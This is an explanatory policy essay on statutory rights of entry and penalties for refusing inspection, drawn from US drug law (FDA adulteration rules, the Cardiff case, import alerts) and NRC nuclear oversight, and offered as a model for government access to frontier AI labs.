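# Rights of entry and penalties for refusing inspection as a model for government access to AI labs

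## What is a statutory right of entry?

A statutory right of entry is a legal power to enter and inspect a business whether or not its owner agrees. A legislature grants it to a particular kind of official for a particular purpose, such as checking that a drug factory is clean or that a mine is safe to work in. Such powers are common. The United Kingdom has around 900, according to the British government's guidance *Powers of entry* (2013). That figure follows a review in 2013 and 2014, in which ministers examined 1,237 powers and agreed to reduce the number to 912.

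The consequences of refusing an inspection vary widely. If a drug factory turns away an inspector from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the drugs made there become legally "adulterated", which makes them unlawful to sell even if nothing is physically wrong with them. The FDA's guidance for industry, *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing* (2024), describes the rule and its many applications. An AI lab is a company that develops frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In most countries, a lab may refuse government inspections indefinitely and continue selling its models.

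Whether lawmakers could apply the factory rule to AI labs depends on what the rule consists of and on how much a government can already learn without it.

### Four ways to get information out of a company

Suppose officials hear that a lab has a new model far better at breaking into computer networks than anything on the market. The lab has not released it, but its engineers use it every day to write code and run experiments. This is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without releasing it. The officials want to know what the model can do and who is monitoring it.

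Part of the answer is in the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A lab has good reason to guard them, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Another part is in test results, logs and messages between staff. An API is an interface that lets users send a model inputs and get outputs without seeing inside it. Outsiders can learn a fair amount about a released model through its API, but this one may have no API open to them.

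The officials can ask the company for access. Access by consent is voluntary, and the company can narrow or withdraw it, but it is sometimes very extensive. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company now lets outsiders from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, see much of what its own employees can see. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, describes the pledge behind this, which covers desks in the company's offices, access badges, and access to its training and safety procedures. Ough writes that earlier evaluators had worked with the labs on a "limited, precarious and often remote basis".

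Consent can also be quick, since a willing company can admit inspectors right away, but the company sets the terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping rival developers. METR's staff had seen the evidence, so the redactions limited only what they could tell others, including any government that reads the published assessment. A drug inspector must also keep trade secrets, but works for the government, so the government itself has access to the evidence.

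The accord that President Trump and the leaders of several large technology companies signed in September 2026 also rests on consent, so a company that changed its mind would break a promise but no law. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to partner with an external auditor and that Trump called the document "morally binding".

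A demand for documents has more force, because ignoring it is an offence or at least costs money. US drug law has a well-developed version. Under *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, the FDA may require a maker of drugs or devices to send in any records that an inspector could have read on site, either before a visit or in place of one. The company must answer within a reasonable time and at its own expense, and the FDA must describe what it wants and explain why. Nobody has to travel, so one official can write to ten companies in a morning. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, has had a power of this kind since August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that the office can evaluate a model through its API or source code, and that fines back both powers.

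A document demand relies on the company to do the searching. It reaches only records that someone made and kept, and only if an official who has never seen the files can describe them well enough. The FDA lists ways a firm might strip or restrict its electronic records before handing them over, such as deleting columns from a spreadsheet, exporting a report without all its data fields, or locking a worksheet so that nobody can search or sort it. A document demand can also be slow, since the FDA may excuse a delay if the records are voluminous or stored at another site.

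In AI, the records may not exist. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Such state laws require developers to report safety incidents, but LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that they don't specify what investigation follows or what evidence the developer must keep. An official who asks for the logs of an incident six months later may find that none exist.

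A court warrant allows officers to search a particular place for particular things themselves, even against the owner's will. The difficulty is getting one. For a criminal search warrant, officers need evidence that a crime has probably taken place and that traces of it are at the address. A rumour about a model would not meet that standard, and building the model may not be a crime anyway. US courts also issue administrative warrants, which permit regulatory inspections with less justification. (Whether the US Constitution would require one at an AI lab is a separate and difficult question.) Officers can enter within hours of a judge signing a warrant, but gathering the grounds for it may take months, and it covers only one search.

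A standing right of entry lets officials enter premises without the occupier's agreement or any suspicion of wrongdoing. The legislature has already authorized entry to a whole class of premises, so officials don't have to justify each visit. The FDA's *CPG Sec. 130.100 Inspectional Authority; Refusal to Permit Inspection* (1980), a short policy guide, states that the legality of an inspection "depends not on consent but on the validity of statutory authority" and that an inspector needs no warrant.

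Officials can make such a visit on the day they decide to. They can also learn things that no document contains, such as whether people work the way the manual describes, or how an engineer answers without a week to prepare. In the example, officials could sit beside the lab's staff and watch the new model at work. In one respect this is the most intrusive of the four routes, because it applies to firms that nobody suspects of anything. Legislatures therefore limit this power. FDA inspectors, for example, must inspect at reasonable times, within reasonable limits and in a reasonable manner.

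### The six parts of an access law

British officials use the term "associated powers" for what an inspector may do after entering a site, such as searching, seizing items or collecting samples. Without some of these powers, an inspector can see little more than what the occupier chooses to show. A working access law has to cover six questions. Most of the examples here come from drug law because its text is unusually explicit.

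1. Who may enter? In US drug law it is an officer or employee whom the government has designated, and who shows credentials at the door. The officials need not all be civil servants. For certain medical devices the FDA accredits private inspectors, who must have no ownership or financial ties to the manufacturers, and an eligible firm may choose its inspector from the FDA's list.

2. What triggers a visit? FDA investigators come for routine surveillance, for cause (when there is a specific reason for concern), or because a company has applied for approval of a product. A law that allowed visits only for cause would put the regulator back in the position of needing evidence before it may look for evidence. At the other extreme, a government can station a resident inspector permanently at one site, and then no trigger is necessary.

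3. Is there advance notice, a warning to the business that an inspection is coming? The FDA usually gives none for routine and for-cause visits to drug factories, while for device makers the law requires it except in for-cause cases. The British code of practice on powers of entry leans towards warning: where notice is practicable, it should usually be at least 48 hours, according to the law firm Howard Kennedy's *Powers of entry*. The "written notice" in the US drug statute is something else, a paper that the inspector hands over on arrival.

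4. What may inspectors see and copy? At a drug factory the answer is "all things therein" that bear on a violation, including records, processes and controls. The U.S. Code then takes several things out again: financial data, pricing data, most sales and personnel data, and research data other than certain kinds, chiefly data on new drugs and devices that companies must report anyway. A lawmaker who copied that list for AI would exclude much of what a lab has to show. Samples raise a problem of their own. A factory loses nothing much when an inspector takes away a bottle of tablets, whereas a copy of the model weights is the entire product.

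5. Whom may inspectors question? The inspection section of the drug statute speaks of premises, things and records, and has no express power to interview anyone. The FDA gets part of the way by another road. It treats a refusal to permit access to site personnel as a limit on the inspection, and it may count it as delay if a firm leaves an investigator in a conference room for an unreasonable time without the responsible people.

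6. What follows a refusal? A refusal penalty is any legal consequence of refusing, delaying or limiting an inspection, from a fine to loss of the right to sell. The law has to fix its size and also define what counts as a refusal, which is less obvious than it sounds. The FDA includes plain inaction, such as not answering an investigator's calls when there are clearly people at work inside. It may excuse a factory that keeps an investigator out of a sterile area until he or she has put on the required gown.

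These answers depend on one another. A right to see everything is less useful if inspectors must give two weeks' notice, and an unannounced visit achieves little if nobody has to answer the inspectors' questions.

### Why the penalty belongs to the right

The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made it a crime to refuse entry or inspection "as authorized" by the act's inspection section, but that section authorized inspectors to enter only after requesting and obtaining permission. Cardiff, the head of an apple-processing company, withheld permission, and a trial court convicted him. An appeals court reversed the conviction, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the reversal in 1952. A factory manager who reads that inspectors need his permission has no fair warning that withholding it is a crime.

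Congress fixed the statute in August 1953. It removed the requirement that inspectors request and obtain permission, and instead required them to present credentials and a written notice, according to the notes to the U.S. Code. Congress did not need to create a new offence, because refusing entry "as authorized" was already prohibited. It still is, but since 1953 the authorisation has not depended on the permission of the person refusing.

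Cardiff's case concerned a penalty with no real right behind it. The reverse defect, a right with no penalty, is easier to overlook because a statute saying that inspectors "may enter" seems complete. A company with something to hide will refuse entry, because the visit may do it serious harm and refusing carries no penalty. Only companies with nothing to hide will let the inspectors in. The regulator is therefore back to access by consent, and ends up inspecting the firms it least needs to inspect.

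A bare right of entry is slightly more useful than a written request, even when the company refuses. The refusal tells officials where to look next and may embarrass the company, and officials can always go to a judge. But going to a judge is slower, and by then the company knows what is coming and has time to prepare.

A firm can also defeat an inspection without refusing entry. The FDA gives the examples of a firm that stops production while the investigator is there and one that sends its staff home for the day and says that the plant is making nothing. An AI lab could do much the same by suspending the internal deployment of a model for the week of an inspection. A penalty only for refusing entry would not cover these tactics, so the adulteration rule applies to an owner who "delays, denies, or limits" an inspection as well as one who refuses it.

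Officials seldom need to go to court when the penalty for refusal matches the right of entry. In fiscal year 1988 the FDA carried out more than 20,000 inspections and asked the Department of Justice to obtain warrants in twelve cases. Many of those firms would no doubt have admitted inspectors without the threat of a penalty, but the figures don't show how many.

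## How does US drug law punish a refused inspection?

A US drug maker that refuses an inspection commits a crime and loses the right to sell whatever the factory made. Congress made refusal a crime in 1938 and added the ban on sales in 2012. Faulty wording undermined the criminal provision for its first fifteen years, and how it failed in Cardiff's case explains much of the law's current wording.

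### The mistake of 1938

The trial court had fined Cardiff $300 plus costs, according to the FDA's official notice of the case, *Alleged refusal to permit factory inspection*. The fine was small, but the Department of Justice considered the case important to enforcement as a whole. It told the U.S. Supreme Court that factory inspections uncovered about 80 percent of violations, and that the FDA had too few inspectors to police the industry by sampling finished goods.

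With one justice dissenting, the Court answered that all this might be true but did not make sense of the statute. If the Act made it a crime only to revoke permission already given, nobody could tell how long a permission lasted or whether permission for one inspection covered the next. The government preferred to read the Act as making every refusal a crime. On that reading, inspection required consent but withholding consent was an offence, so a factory manager faced two contradictory commands.

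Courts will not read a right of entry into a statute merely because its inspection system needs one. The clause that lets inspectors in and the clause that punishes refusal have to be consistent, and even one mention of the owner's agreement in the entry clause can make the penalty unenforceable. A statute that let officials visit an AI lab on terms agreed with the developer, and fined developers who refused a visit, would have the same flaw as the 1938 law.

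Congress could have responded to the decision by requiring inspectors to get consent, without making refusal a crime, or by requiring them to get a warrant from a judge. It considered and rejected both options, according to *Administrative Inspections* (1989), an article on the FDA's powers.

### What section 704 lets inspectors do

Section 704 of the Act (21 U.S.C. § 374) gives inspectors the right of entry. An inspector must hand over a written notice on arrival, but doesn't need a new one for each visit during the same inspection. The inspection must begin and end with reasonable promptness. Before leaving, the inspector gives the firm a written report of any sign of filth, decay or insanitary conditions, and a receipt for any samples.

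Inspections must be reasonable, but Congress did not define "reasonable". The FDA has long interpreted its authority as covering whatever is "reasonably necessary to achieve the objective of the inspection", so a broader objective allows a broader inspection. A firm that thinks an inspector has gone too far can refuse and let a court decide, but since 2012 doing so has put its product at risk if the court rules against it.

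What inspectors may examine depends on what the factory makes. At any regulated plant, including a food plant, they may examine the building, equipment, materials, containers and labelling. If the plant makes prescription drugs, over-the-counter drugs for people, or medical devices, they may also examine records, files, processes and controls that bear on a violation. For devices, this additional access was limited to a narrower class of "restricted" devices until December 2022, when Congress extended it to all devices.

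The wider inspection power does not cover ordinary pharmacies, doctors who prepare medicines for their own patients, or anyone who makes drugs solely for research, teaching or chemical analysis and not for sale. The research exemption is understandable in a law about products on the market, but the same wording in an AI access law might exclude a model that a lab deploys internally but does not sell.

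The wider inspection power also does not cover the excluded kinds of data, though some exclusions have exceptions. Inspectors may see shipment data but no other sales data, so they can trace where a drug went without learning what the customer paid. Personnel files are excluded except for the qualifications of technical and professional staff whose work the Act covers. An inspector can therefore check whether the head of the testing laboratory is a trained chemist but has no right to see that person's salary.

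These exclusions also affect the penalty, because they determine what a firm may black out. The FDA generally accepts a redaction that covers information outside its inspection powers. A redaction that hides anything else limits the inspection. If the list of exclusions were vague, firms could use it to excuse redactions that inspectors would then dispute.

Firms have some protection against leaks. The U.S. Code's list of prohibited acts includes both refusing an inspection and, for officials, revealing a trade secret learned in one, and both carry the same basic criminal penalty. However, the FDA can't cite trade secrecy to withhold information from congressional committees with jurisdiction. The list also forbids companies to mention an inspection report in their advertising, which stops them from presenting an inspection as an endorsement.

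The same section lets the FDA demand records before a visit or instead of one, a power Congress added for drugs in 2012 and for devices in 2022. The FDA may accept the records as meeting the requirements of a routine or pre-approval inspection, and it can still inspect in person. Since 2022, the U.S. Code has also required places that run or analyse studies of drugs and devices to give inspectors access to any electronic system that holds or processes the study data, and to let them examine the equipment and procedures that produced it. This addresses the problem of the stripped spreadsheet better than a demand for copies does, because inspectors can look at the system the copy came from.

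### The crimes of refusing entry and refusing records

Section 301 of the Act makes it an offence to refuse entry or inspection, and a separate offence to refuse to let inspectors see or copy records. Causing someone else to refuse is also an offence, so an executive who orders a refusal by telephone is liable too. A firm can commit the records offence without a visit from an inspector if it ignores a written demand for records.

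Under the U.S. Code, a first offence carries up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. Prosecutors need not prove intent to deceive, but if they do, or if the offender has a previous conviction under the Act, the maximum rises to three years in prison and a $10,000 fine. A general federal sentencing law allows larger fines. Device makers can also face civil penalties of up to $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before adjustment for inflation.

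The government can also ask a court for an injunction ordering the firm to admit inspectors. The Act originally excluded both offences from the courts' power to issue injunctions, and Congress did not remove the exclusions until October 1962. From 1953 until then, refusing entry was an enforceable crime, but a judge could not use the Act's injunction power to stop it.

The weakness of all these remedies is that a prosecution takes time and punishes a refusal after it has happened. In the meantime, the company can go on selling. A manager may well fear a year in prison, but a $1,000 fine is too small to deter a large manufacturer. If the manager and the factory are in another country, the manager is also unlikely to go to prison.

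### How refusal makes a drug adulterated

In July 2012 Congress added paragraph 501(j) to the legal definition of an adulterated drug, through Section 707 of the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act. Under its current wording, a drug is adulterated if it has been made, processed, packed or held at a site whose owner, operator or agent "delays, denies, or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit entry or inspection". Another act extended the paragraph to devices in August 2017.

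To use this paragraph, the government has to show that the drug passed through the site and that someone in charge of the site obstructed an inspection. It does not have to test the drug. The wording covers goods that a warehouse merely stores. It also contains no dates, so on a literal reading it applies to drugs the factory made before the refusal as well as after it.

Section 501(j) contains no penalty of its own. It doesn't need one, because the Act already attached consequences to adulteration and a refusal now sets them off:

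- Nobody may ship the drug across state lines, or receive it from another state and deliver it onward. Doing so is a crime with the same basic penalties as refusing entry.
- The government can ask a court to order the seizure of the goods.
- It can ask for an injunction against further shipments.
- At the border, the FDA can have the goods refused entry.

The ban on receiving adulterated drugs also applies to the factory's customers. A distributor that received the drugs in good faith is exempt from the basic criminal penalty if it names its supplier when the FDA asks. A company that ships a drug onward can protect itself with a signed guarantee from a US supplier that the drug is not adulterated. Once a refusal becomes known, it is hard for a distributor to claim good faith, and no supplier can honestly sign the guarantee. Customers then have their own reasons to press the factory to admit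 the inspectors.

The U.S. Code allows up to 20 years in prison for intentionally adulterating a drug in a way likely to cause serious harm or death, but only when the adulteration involves such things as filth, false strength or substituted ingredients. A refusal under 501(j) does not carry this penalty.

For decades before section 501(j), a drug could count as adulterated even if nobody had found anything wrong with it. The original Act already covered drugs prepared in insanitary conditions where they *may* have become contaminated. In 1962 Congress added drugs from factories whose methods fall short of current good manufacturing practice, the FDA's standard for how to run a plant. Section 501(j) extends the term to drugs from factories whose methods the FDA has been unable to check.

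### What counts as refusal

Congress ordered the FDA to explain broad words like "delays" and "limits". The agency issued its first final guidance in October 2014 and the current version, which adds devices, in June 2024. According to the notice announcing the current version, *Circumstances That Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device*, the FDA made no substantial changes to the draft after public comment. The same conduct can fall under several of the four categories. Most of the categories come with explanations that the FDA may accept.

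| Category | Conduct that may make the product adulterated | Explanation the FDA may accept |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying | Agreeing to no start date; closing a working area to the investigator until a later day | The plant makes the drug once a month and wants the visit to coincide with production; records need translating into English |
| Denying | Rejecting any attempt to schedule a visit; falsely claiming to make no drugs | The plant is closed for scheduled maintenance when an unannounced investigator arrives |
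| Limiting | Cutting short the time for watching production; blocking samples or necessary photographs; handing over only some of the records | The investigator lacks the safety training that workplace rules require for that area; photography would damage the product |
| Refusing | Leaving doors locked; not answering attempts to arrange a visit | The guidance gives no example |

An idle factory may or may not count as a refused inspection, depending on why it is idle. The investigator may have arrived during planned maintenance, or the manager may have sent everyone home that morning. A firm is in a much better position if it can produce a maintenance schedule written before the investigator arrived.

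The penalty gives great force to the FDA's own view of its powers, as its position on photography shows. Section 704 does not mention cameras, but the FDA regards photographs as integral to an inspection and may treat resistance to them as a limit on it if the investigator considers them necessary. A company's lawyers might think this goes beyond the statute, and a court might agree. But few firms will test the question over a photograph, because their product would be arguably unlawful to sell while the case went on.

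The guidance also partly addresses the complaint in Cardiff's case that the manager had no fair warning. But it binds neither the FDA nor the public, and the phrase "reasonable explanation" does not appear in 501(j). An explanation that keeps a product from being deemed adulterated may also fail to protect the firm under another provision.

A fixed deadline would be clearer because it leaves less room for argument about motives. The FDA has used one for foreign food factories. A factory is treated as refusing if it does not permit an inspection within 24 hours of the request, unless it and the FDA agree on another period. However, a deadline does not address a factory that lets inspectors in on time and then hides the records.

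### Factories abroad

The FDA can ask a judge for help when a factory in the United States refuses an inspection. It cannot do this when the factory is in another country, where US officers have no power to force entry, but it can stop the factory's goods at the border.

Before section 501(j) existed, the FDA already had an import alert, a standing instruction to border staff, for firms that refused foreign inspections. It introduced the alert in November 2010, according to BioSpace's *US FDA Published Brand New Import Alert Category Relating to FDA Facility* (2010). The charge came under section 801(a)(1), according to WATTAgNet's *FDA publishes new import alert category*, and for drugs that clause covers goods that appear to come from insanitary conditions. The FDA was in effect inferring insanitary conditions from the refusal. Section 501(j) made the refusal itself the legal ground, so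 the FDA no longer needed that inference.

The alert for drugs is now number 66-79. To see how it works, suppose a factory outside the United States makes blood-pressure tablets for American pharmacies. An FDA investigator arrives on the agreed day and asks to see the testing laboratory. Although people are plainly working inside, the manager says it is closed until Thursday and gives no reason.

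The guidance lists almost exactly this conduct as a delay, so the tablets may now count as adulterated. The FDA can put the factory on the alert's "Red List" (FDA, 2026). When the next shipment reaches a US port, staff may detain it without examining it. The importer can submit evidence, but a laboratory report showing that the tablets are pure would not rebut the charge, which is that the factory delayed the inspection.

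If the FDA refuses the shipment, the importer has 90 days under the U.S. Code to export it, or longer if regulations allow, before the government destroys it. The owner or the importer pays for storage. The factory generally stays on the list until the FDA has completed an inspection, so it has to wait for the agency to schedule one. The factory may submit private auditors' reports, but the agency uses them only to decide which inspections to do first.

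The standard of proof at the border is low. Section 801 requires that an article be refused entry if it "appears", from samples "or otherwise", to be adulterated, and a documented refusal of inspection is enough to meet that test. To seize the same tablets inside the United States, the government would have to persuade a court. The rule is therefore easiest to apply to foreign factories, where the FDA's other powers are weakest.

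A factory with bad practices gains less by refusing inspection than its owners might hope, because border staff can detain its goods whether it refuses or fails. A factory that fails can be listed under the FDA's *Import Alert 66-40*, which covers drugs whose manufacturing methods appear to fall short. Refusing may still give the factory time to clean up or destroy evidence, but the factory cannot count on selling to Americans in the meantime.

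The penalty depends on the factory's interest in selling to American customers, so a foreign plant that sells only elsewhere loses nothing. Even a plant inside the United States can partly avoid the penalty, because the Act does not treat a drug as adulterated if it is solely for export, meets the foreign buyer's specifications, is labeled for export and breaks no law of the destination country.

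### Surprise visits and remote assessments

The FDA has usually given foreign drug factories, unlike American ones, advance notice of inspections, although the Act did not require it to. In May 2025 the agency announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad. A surprise visit gives a factory less time to prepare and more reason to delay the inspectors, so the FDA needs a penalty for refusal more when it gives less notice.

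The FDA can also check a firm's records or operations from a distance, which it calls a remote regulatory assessment. Its June 2025 guidance divides these assessments into mandatory and voluntary ones. A firm may decline a voluntary assessment, such as a live video tour, but must comply with a demand for records under section 704. Since a December 2024 revision, Import Alert 66-79 has expressly covered factories that do not respond to such a demand.

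The FDA does use this power. The Pink Sheet's *Many Drug Manufacturing Sites Pay A Stiff Price For Ignoring US FDA*, a trade-press report, cites an FDA compliance official as saying that more and more factories were going on import alert for ignoring such demands. This leverage takes the FDA little effort, since it can block a factory's exports to the United States over one unanswered letter.

The legal basis for punishing a refused records demand is a little less clear than for a refused visit. Section 501(j) punishes interference with "an inspection", and a demand for records may come instead of one. The FDA explains the connection most clearly for records it wants before a visit, since not having them can delay or limit that visit. When no visit is planned, the agency relies on its broader position that withholding records it may lawfully demand can itself limit an inspection. A legislature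 writing a new law could avoid this dispute by naming remote records demands in the penalty clause.

In September 2025 the FDA went further for the active ingredients of GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. Anderson (2025) reports that border staff must detain these ingredients unless the maker is on a "Green List" of firms that have shown they meet manufacturing standards. The agency had inspected or remotely assessed 48 sites and found nearly a fifth of them non-compliant. It no longer has to prove a refusal to detain these ingredients, because a factory that never lets anyone check its methods has a harder time getting onto the list.

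### Sound medicines and shortages

Section 501(j) can make pure tablets from a well-run factory unlawful to sell because its manager refused an inspection. The factory loses money, but patients may also go without treatment, and there could be a shortage if few other plants make the drug.

One reason to punish the refusal itself is that nobody outside the factory knows whether the tablets are good. Testing can show that a sample is sound, but it reveals little about the next batch or about whether staff have been discarding bad results, so inspectors visit the plant to find out. If the FDA had to prove a defect before a refusal could be punished, the rule would favor the firms that are best at hiding defects.

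The FDA has discretion in applying these penalties. It can accept an explanation, and under its guidance the listed conduct only "may" make a product adulterated. Border staff "may" detain goods from a listed factory, and the agency's drug centre evaluates evidence from importers case by case. The U.S. Code also requires that a copy of the inspector's report go promptly to the FDA's shortage specialists if the factory makes certain drugs that are in shortage or have been in the past five years.

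FDA discretion is a weaker safeguard than an exception in the statute. A related provision of the U.S. Code generally bars commercial imports of foreign-made prescription drugs that the manufacturer has not authorized for the US market, but it lets the FDA make an exception for a drug on the shortage list. Section 501(j) has no such exception. Under the import alert, commercial shipments from listed factories are generally not candidates for leniency, so much depends on whether the FDA lists the factory.

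Discretion also weakens enforcement, because the threat to block a drug is least believable against the suppliers that are hardest to replace. The only maker of an essential drug knows that the FDA will hesitate to block the product, and can be more difficult with inspectors than a factory with ten competitors. An AI lab could gain the same advantage if hospitals or government departments came to depend on its model.

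## How do nuclear inspectors get unfettered access?

Operators of US nuclear power plants accept inspection as a condition of their licences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, has resident inspectors with offices at the plants. An inspector can arrive at three in the morning, show a badge and walk to the control room as staff do, without anyone warning the crew.

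### Consent given in advance

Congress left it to the NRC to write the rule governing this access. Section 161 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, authorizes the agency to demand reports and records and to provide for whatever inspections of licensed activities the Act's purposes require. In drug law, by contrast, Congress wrote most of the inspection powers into the statute. An agency can revise its own rule faster than Congress can amend a statute, which helps when a technology changes quickly but also makes the rule easier to weaken.

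Unlike the inspection section of the drug statute, section 161 also lets the NRC put people under oath and subpoena them to testify or produce documents.

The NRC proposed the current form of its access rule in May 1978, as it began stationing inspectors at plants full time. Florida Power & Light objected that the rule violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. Davis (1979), the acting head of the NRC's inspection office, responded in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 and 70 to Provide for On Site*, a paper asking the commissioners to approve the final rule. Davis argued that "all licensees and permit holders have consented in advance to lawful inspections", and that nuclear plants belong to a class of heavily regulated businesses that the Supreme Court had exempted from the usual warrant requirement.

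Agreeing to inspection as a condition of a licence is very different from granting access voluntarily. A nuclear operator agrees once, before it knows what inspectors will want to see, and it cannot withdraw its agreement and keep the licence. The duty also applies to companies that have only applied for a licence or are still building, so inspectors can watch workers pour the concrete years before the reactor sells any electricity.

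### What the access rule requires

Section 50.70 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires an operator to let the NRC inspect its records, premises, activities and nuclear materials (FindLaw, 2025). Because the rule covers activities, inspectors can watch a pump test as well as read the report on it afterwards. The inspection must relate to the licence and serve the purposes of the Act, but unlike drug law, the rule has no list of excluded data.

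One company proposed restricting inspectors' access to operations that involved proprietary information. As Davis reported, the NRC refused, because federal employees must by law keep such information confidential and the agency checks every inspection report for it before publication. The NRC thus protects trade secrets by controlling what inspectors may disclose, while still letting them see everything relevant.

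The operator must also give the inspectors a rent-free office on site for their exclusive use. The office must be convenient to the plant, have full access to it, and be private enough that nobody outside can see or hear the people inside. The rule's suggested size for a site with one reactor is 250 square feet. The operator supplies heat, light and cleaning, and the NRC brings its own furniture and communications equipment. A worker can therefore talk to an inspector without a manager listening, and an inspector can telephone headquarters without using the company's equipment.

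The requirement to provide inspectors with an office drew more opposition than their right to move freely around the plant. Of the 26 comments on the 1978 proposal, sixteen called the space requirement excessive, ten objected to providing the space free, and eight raised concerns about access. General Atomics compared providing the office to quartering troops. The Omaha Public Power District complained that a manager at its own plant had less space. The NRC kept the office requirement but turned the minimum size into a guideline, requiring only that the space be comparable to other offices at the site.

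The central clause gives resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Other inspectors get the same access if the NRC's regional administrator has named them as likely to inspect that plant. All of them must identify themselves and follow the plant's controls for security, radiation protection and personal safety. Because the clause ties inspectors' access to that of employees, the NRC doesn't have to list doors and computer systems. This also makes access hard to reduce, since an operator couldn't keep inspectors out of an area without also keeping out the employees it needs to run the plant.

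Finally, employees and contractors at a reactor must not tell anyone else there that an inspector has arrived or is present, unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC added this ban after its 1979 draft. Without it, a guard at the gate could phone the control room, and the crew would have as long to prepare as the inspector took to walk across the site. At an AI lab, an employee could warn colleagues with one message on the company chat.

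### The argument over escorts

Operators soon sought to put conditions on "unfettered" access. In October 1979 Wisconsin Electric told the NRC how it planned to apply the new rule at its Point Beach plant. Inspectors would first attend an entrance meeting, then tour the plant with an escort. If they came unannounced outside normal hours, the company might have to call an escort in from home, which it said would cause a minor delay. It justified the escorts on grounds of safety and liability, since it believed the NRC would not pay for damage an inspector caused.

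The NRC's *Inspector Access to Facilities*, which records the episode and a memorandum of May 1980, gives the agency lawyers' response. They applied the comparison with employees literally. If the plant requires new employees to take a training course or have an escort while they learn the site, inspectors must accept the same. Once inspectors know the site, the plant must let them in immediately and without an escort, though it may insist on one for non-resident inspectors in vital, radioactive or contaminated areas. Otherwise, holding an inspector at the gate for longer than a regular employee is a violation. The company could file a claim for damage under the NRC's existing procedure.

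The lawyers' answer lets both sides measure whether access is unfettered. If employees clear the gate in five minutes and guards hold the inspector for twenty, nobody has to argue about whether twenty minutes is "reasonable", a word drug law relies on heavily.

### Truthful records and private conversations

An inspector who can go anywhere still depends on what people say and on what they have written down. Other NRC rules deal with this:

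- Section 50.9 requires the information an operator gives the NRC, and the records it must keep, to be complete and accurate in all material respects. An operator that learns of something with significant implications for public safety must report it even if no other rule asks for it.
- Section 50.5 forbids deliberate misconduct, including knowingly giving the NRC false or incomplete information on a matter of substance. It applies to individual employees and contractors as well as to the company, so an engineer cannot hide behind an employer.
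- Section 50.7 forbids an operator to punish workers for raising safety concerns with the NRC or with their own managers. A worker who loses a job this way can seek a remedy from the Department of Labor, and the NRC can penalize the operator.
- Part 19 lets inspectors talk privately with workers, and lets any worker take a suspected violation to an inspector in private. Managers may accompany inspectors during other parts of an inspection but have no right to sit in on these conversations.

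Part 19 also allows a workers' representative to accompany inspectors. According to FindLaw's *Presence of representatives of licensees and regulated entities, and workers during inspections* (2025), a representative entering an area with proprietary information must already have the operator's clearance.

The right to talk privately with inspectors would do little without the rule against retaliation, because workers who expect to be fired for talking will not talk. The right of entry and the duty of accuracy also support each other. Inspectors who can compare a maintenance log with the pump it describes have some chance of catching a false record, and the duty of accuracy makes that record a violation even if the pump works.

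### What a refusing operator faces

An operator that turned away an inspector would break an NRC regulation, which the Atomic Energy Act penalises. Section 234 set the maximum civil fine at $100,000 per violation, which inflation adjustments have raised to more than $350,000. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The NRC can also order the operator to comply, or it can suspend or revoke the licence. It can make an order effective immediately if safety requires it or the violation was wilful. Section 223 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to wilfully violate a rule that the NRC issued under its inspection power.

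The fine alone might not deter an operator from refusing inspection. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its power at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in about $960,000 a day, more than twice the maximum daily fine for one violation. Losing the licence is a stronger threat, because running a reactor without one is illegal. The operator would lose that income while still paying to guard and cool the fuel.

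The best-known case of false information concerns Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In late 2001 the NRC was considering whether to make the plant shut down by the end of the year so that workers could check the reactor vessel's lid for cracks. The operator, a subsidiary of FirstEnergy, persuaded the agency to wait until February 2002. In March workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the reactor's pressurized water.

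In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million for violations that included giving it incomplete and inaccurate information. In January 2006 the operating company admitted that employees had knowingly misled the agency and agreed to pay $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement with the Department of Justice. Juries later convicted two former employees, who received probation and small fines.

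Davis-Besse had resident inspectors throughout, but their unfettered access did not expose the company's false account of its past inspections in time. The lid was hard to see, and the officials who agreed to the later date relied largely on the company's written account. The duty to tell the truth mattered mainly afterwards, when it gave the government grounds to punish the company.

### Fewer inspection hours since 2025

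The NRC has kept its right of access but is now using it less. Congress told the agency in 2024 to make its oversight more efficient, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reduce "unnecessary burdens" on operators. In July 2025, inspectors began checking the minimum number of items that each procedure allows, rather than the average number they had normally aimed for.

King (2026) proposed larger cuts in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. Together with the 2025 changes and a plan for security inspections, these would reduce routine inspection of a typical two-reactor site by 38 percent, from 2,012 hours a year to roughly 1,250. The commissioners approved the proposal with amendments on March 25, 2026. The staff had wanted a 175-hour team inspection of each plant's engineering every year, but the commissioners made it every three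 years (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). In April they also approved the security plan, which reduces routine security inspection from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

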